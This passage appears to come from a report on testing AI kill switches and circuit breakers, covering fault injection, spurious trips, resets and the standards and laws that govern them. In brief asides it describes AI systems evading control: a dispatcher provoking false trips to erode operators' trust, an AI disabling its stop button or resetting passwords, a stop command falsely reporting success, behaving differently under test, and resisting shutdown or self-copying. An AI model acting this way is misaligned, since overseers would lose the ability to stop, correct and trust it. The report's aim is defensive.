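Even if failures are random, trials cannot show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), which considers such targets for image classifiers, cites the aviation requirement that a key component fail less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

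A safety argument for an AI's breaker therefore needs more than a number. In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, engineers write down each claim along with its *defeaters*, the reasons it might not hold. For the claim "the cabinet blocks every order that would overload the cable", one defeater is that the cabinet wrongly signed an order in a test, which is evidence that the claim is false. Another is that the testers never tried two orders at once, which leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. The engineers then have to answer each defeater with a redesign or better evidence. They can still miss defeaters, but the method stops a long run of successes from hiding the ones they have thought of.

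### A test programme

The utility could test the cabinet that signs the dispatcher's orders in this order:

1. *Inject faults into it.* Give the cabinet a false current reading, stop its clock and corrupt its stored limit. It should detect each fault, stop signing orders and raise an alarm.
2. *Remove it.* Switch the cabinet off while the dispatcher is working. The batteries should reject new orders and go to their fallback when the last signed order expires.
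3. *Delay it.* Hold back its replies by one second, then five, then thirty. No battery should carry out an order after its signature has expired.
4. *Trip it in live operation.* Make it refuse a real order from the real dispatcher.
5. *Confirm that the effects stopped.* Measure what the batteries do after the refusal.
6. *Test the reset.* Check who can restore normal operation and what happens when they do.

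The utility should run the first three steps on a replica or a single battery, so it learns how the fallback behaves before risking a live trip that could black out the street.

An engineer can test a live trip without a real overload by lowering the cabinet's limit from 5 megawatts to 2 on a quiet evening and waiting for an ordinary order that exceeds it. This tests the sensor, rule and actuator together, but not the 5-megawatt setting. She should afterwards restore that setting and check it on the replica with an injected reading just above 5 megawatts. She should also keep information about the test from the AI dispatcher, since it may change the dispatcher's behavior during the test.

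Process plants test emergency shut-off valves by moving them only part of the way, so that production can continue. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it closes completely. A test that halts one software agent out of a hundred has the same weakness, because the system that revokes credentials might still fail if it had to revoke a hundred at once.

The fifth step needs an instrument that doesn't depend on the breaker. For the batteries, this is the meter on the cable. For a coding agent, somebody has to check from outside for running processes, open connections and new charges on the account. This check is needed because one agent's stop command reported success while its process kept running. The tester should record the time from the stop order to the last effect, and keep watching long enough to catch jobs scheduled for later.

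Resets get less attention than trips, although they can undo what a trip achieved. The tester should first try to reset the cabinet from the dispatcher's own accounts, which should fail, and then turn the cabinet off and on to confirm that it stays tripped. When an authorised engineer resets it, the batteries shouldn't carry out the backlog of orders all at once.

If a person has to order the stop, the drill should start with that person. It would quickly show whether anyone has the authority to give the order, and whether that person answers the phone in the middle of the night. Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find such authority in developers' public documents.

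### Trips without a cause

A *spurious* trip happens when nothing is wrong. Integrity levels measure only failures to act, so a relay that cut off the street's power every week could still meet level 4. Letting either of two relays cut the cable, as with the substation watchdogs, reduces missed overloads but doubles the number of spurious trips.

People respond to spurious trips by switching the device off, and the time it spends off counts directly towards the chance of failure. Suppose the relay trips without cause four times a year, and each time the staff bypass it for two days while they investigate:

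8 ÷ 365 + 0.0044 ≈ 0.026

The relay is now six times as likely to fail on demand and has dropped from level 2 to level 1, although its hardware is no worse. The utility should therefore record every bypass, display it to the operators and make it expire automatically. The dispatcher must not be able to start a bypass. An adversarial dispatcher could also provoke trips on purpose until the staff stopped trusting the relay, so engineers should look for a pattern in trips that seem to have no cause.

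Another way to reduce the pressure is to make genuine trips rarer. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, consider ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If leaked hydrogen becomes concentrated enough to burn, it automatically triggers an emergency shutdown, which is costly and disruptive. They trained an AI to forecast how a leak will spread, so that operators can act before the shutdown triggers. The shutdown still triggers at the same limit and runs on a conventional controller that doesn't depend on the AI. So far they have tested the forecasts on recorded releases in a test channel, not on a ship.

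Spurious trips would matter far more for a breaker on a widely used AI model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt business operations overnight, and that a switch people trigger too readily could itself cause economic harm.

### Standards for industry and AI

In the process industries, IEC 61511 requires enough separation between a plant's ordinary control system and its safety system that the control system can't compromise the safety system, unless engineers build both to the same safety standard. Engineers can credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. A plant that let an AI run production would still need a separate safety system. These rules cover much of what the utility needs, but they don't specifically address an AI that also maintains the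 safety system, and maintenance was the route Triton used to reach its target.

Two documents from the standards bodies ISO and IEC deal with AI directly. One of them, ISO/IEC TR 5469 from 2024, sorts AI by how it relates to the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues explain that its six usage levels run from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where separation and limits on the AI's behaviour keep it from affecting the safety function. TR 5469 also defines three technology classes. Existing safety standards can cover class I fully and class II partly, but cannot cover class III.

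Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen forecaster at level D, which lets them rely on existing standards for the shutdown. The battery dispatcher would also qualify if it could only send orders to the cabinet. If it could reset the engineer's password, it would no longer be at level D, because it could affect the safety function. The classification can therefore account for an AI that can reach its monitor, but only if someone traces the AI's administrative powers before choosing the level. Level D also doesn't prevent the AI and the shutdown from relying on the same sensor readings, as they can in the hydrogen system.

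TR 5469 is guidance and leaves some gaps without recommendations. As of October 2026, its intended successor, TS 22440, was still a draft.

The companion document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, is about whether people can take control of an AI. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, summarise its topics as observing the system, transferring control, reacting to uncertainty and verifying that control works. They conclude that infrastructure operators should accept more autonomy only where people can still monitor the AI, interrupt it and take over in time. An AI that could block the handover would not meet this condition, but testing the handover while the AI cooperates reveals little about what would happen if it resisted.

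### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". The provider can build this in or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. For the dispatcher after the storm, the button would have to start the fallback.

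These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

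Whether the dispatcher is a safety component depends on what its failure could cause. The amended Act excludes AI that only optimises performance, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. The exclusion might cover a dispatcher that only saves money on ordinary evenings, but probably not one that keeps medical equipment running after a storm.

Article 14 doesn't explicitly prohibit an AI that can disable its own stop button. A regulator could argue that such a button doesn't really enable anyone to stop the system. That argument seems right but is untested. Sharma and Pursiainen read the Act as calling, where relevant, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. That wording is in a recital, an introductory note that guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself.

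AI in machines such as factory robots comes under a different law, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must add the AI Act's relevant requirements to the regulation by August 2, 2028. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The regulation also bars a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if the change could create a hazard. This comes close to forbidding an AI from raising its own limit. The rule for warning devices on mobile machines is weaker. The text on EUR-Lex requires that nobody be able to disable them "unintentionally" and that operators be able to tell when a safety-critical one has failed, but this rule does not bar the machine's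 own AI from disabling them deliberately.

| Rule | Status | An AI that can affect its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Current standard | Covered in part, by separating safety from control |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Covered in part, since level D requires that the AI cannot affect the safety function |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification | Covered indirectly, by verifying that people can take control |
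| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not in the article, only in a recital |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Covered in part, by barring hazardous changes that the machine makes itself |

Laws for AI developers are less specific about stopping a system. Carlucci and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar aim. Neither defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight.

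The United States has no federal law requiring a stop function. Members of Congress introduced several bills between July and September 2026, including an AI Kill Switch Act that would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. California's governor ordered a panel to study kill switches in September 2026, about two years after he vetoed a state requirement for them, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026).

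California's recommendations, which followed in November, address the problem more directly than any of the rules in the table. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that independent bodies would regularly test developers' shutdown procedures and check that models cannot resist shutdown or copy themselves to other servers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that neither California's proposals nor the federal ones are law, and that they don't define what evidence would trigger a shutdown. The tests would also be hard to run well, because an examiner would have to give the model a real chance to resist, in a setting it couldn't recognise as a test, without letting it escape if it succeeded.
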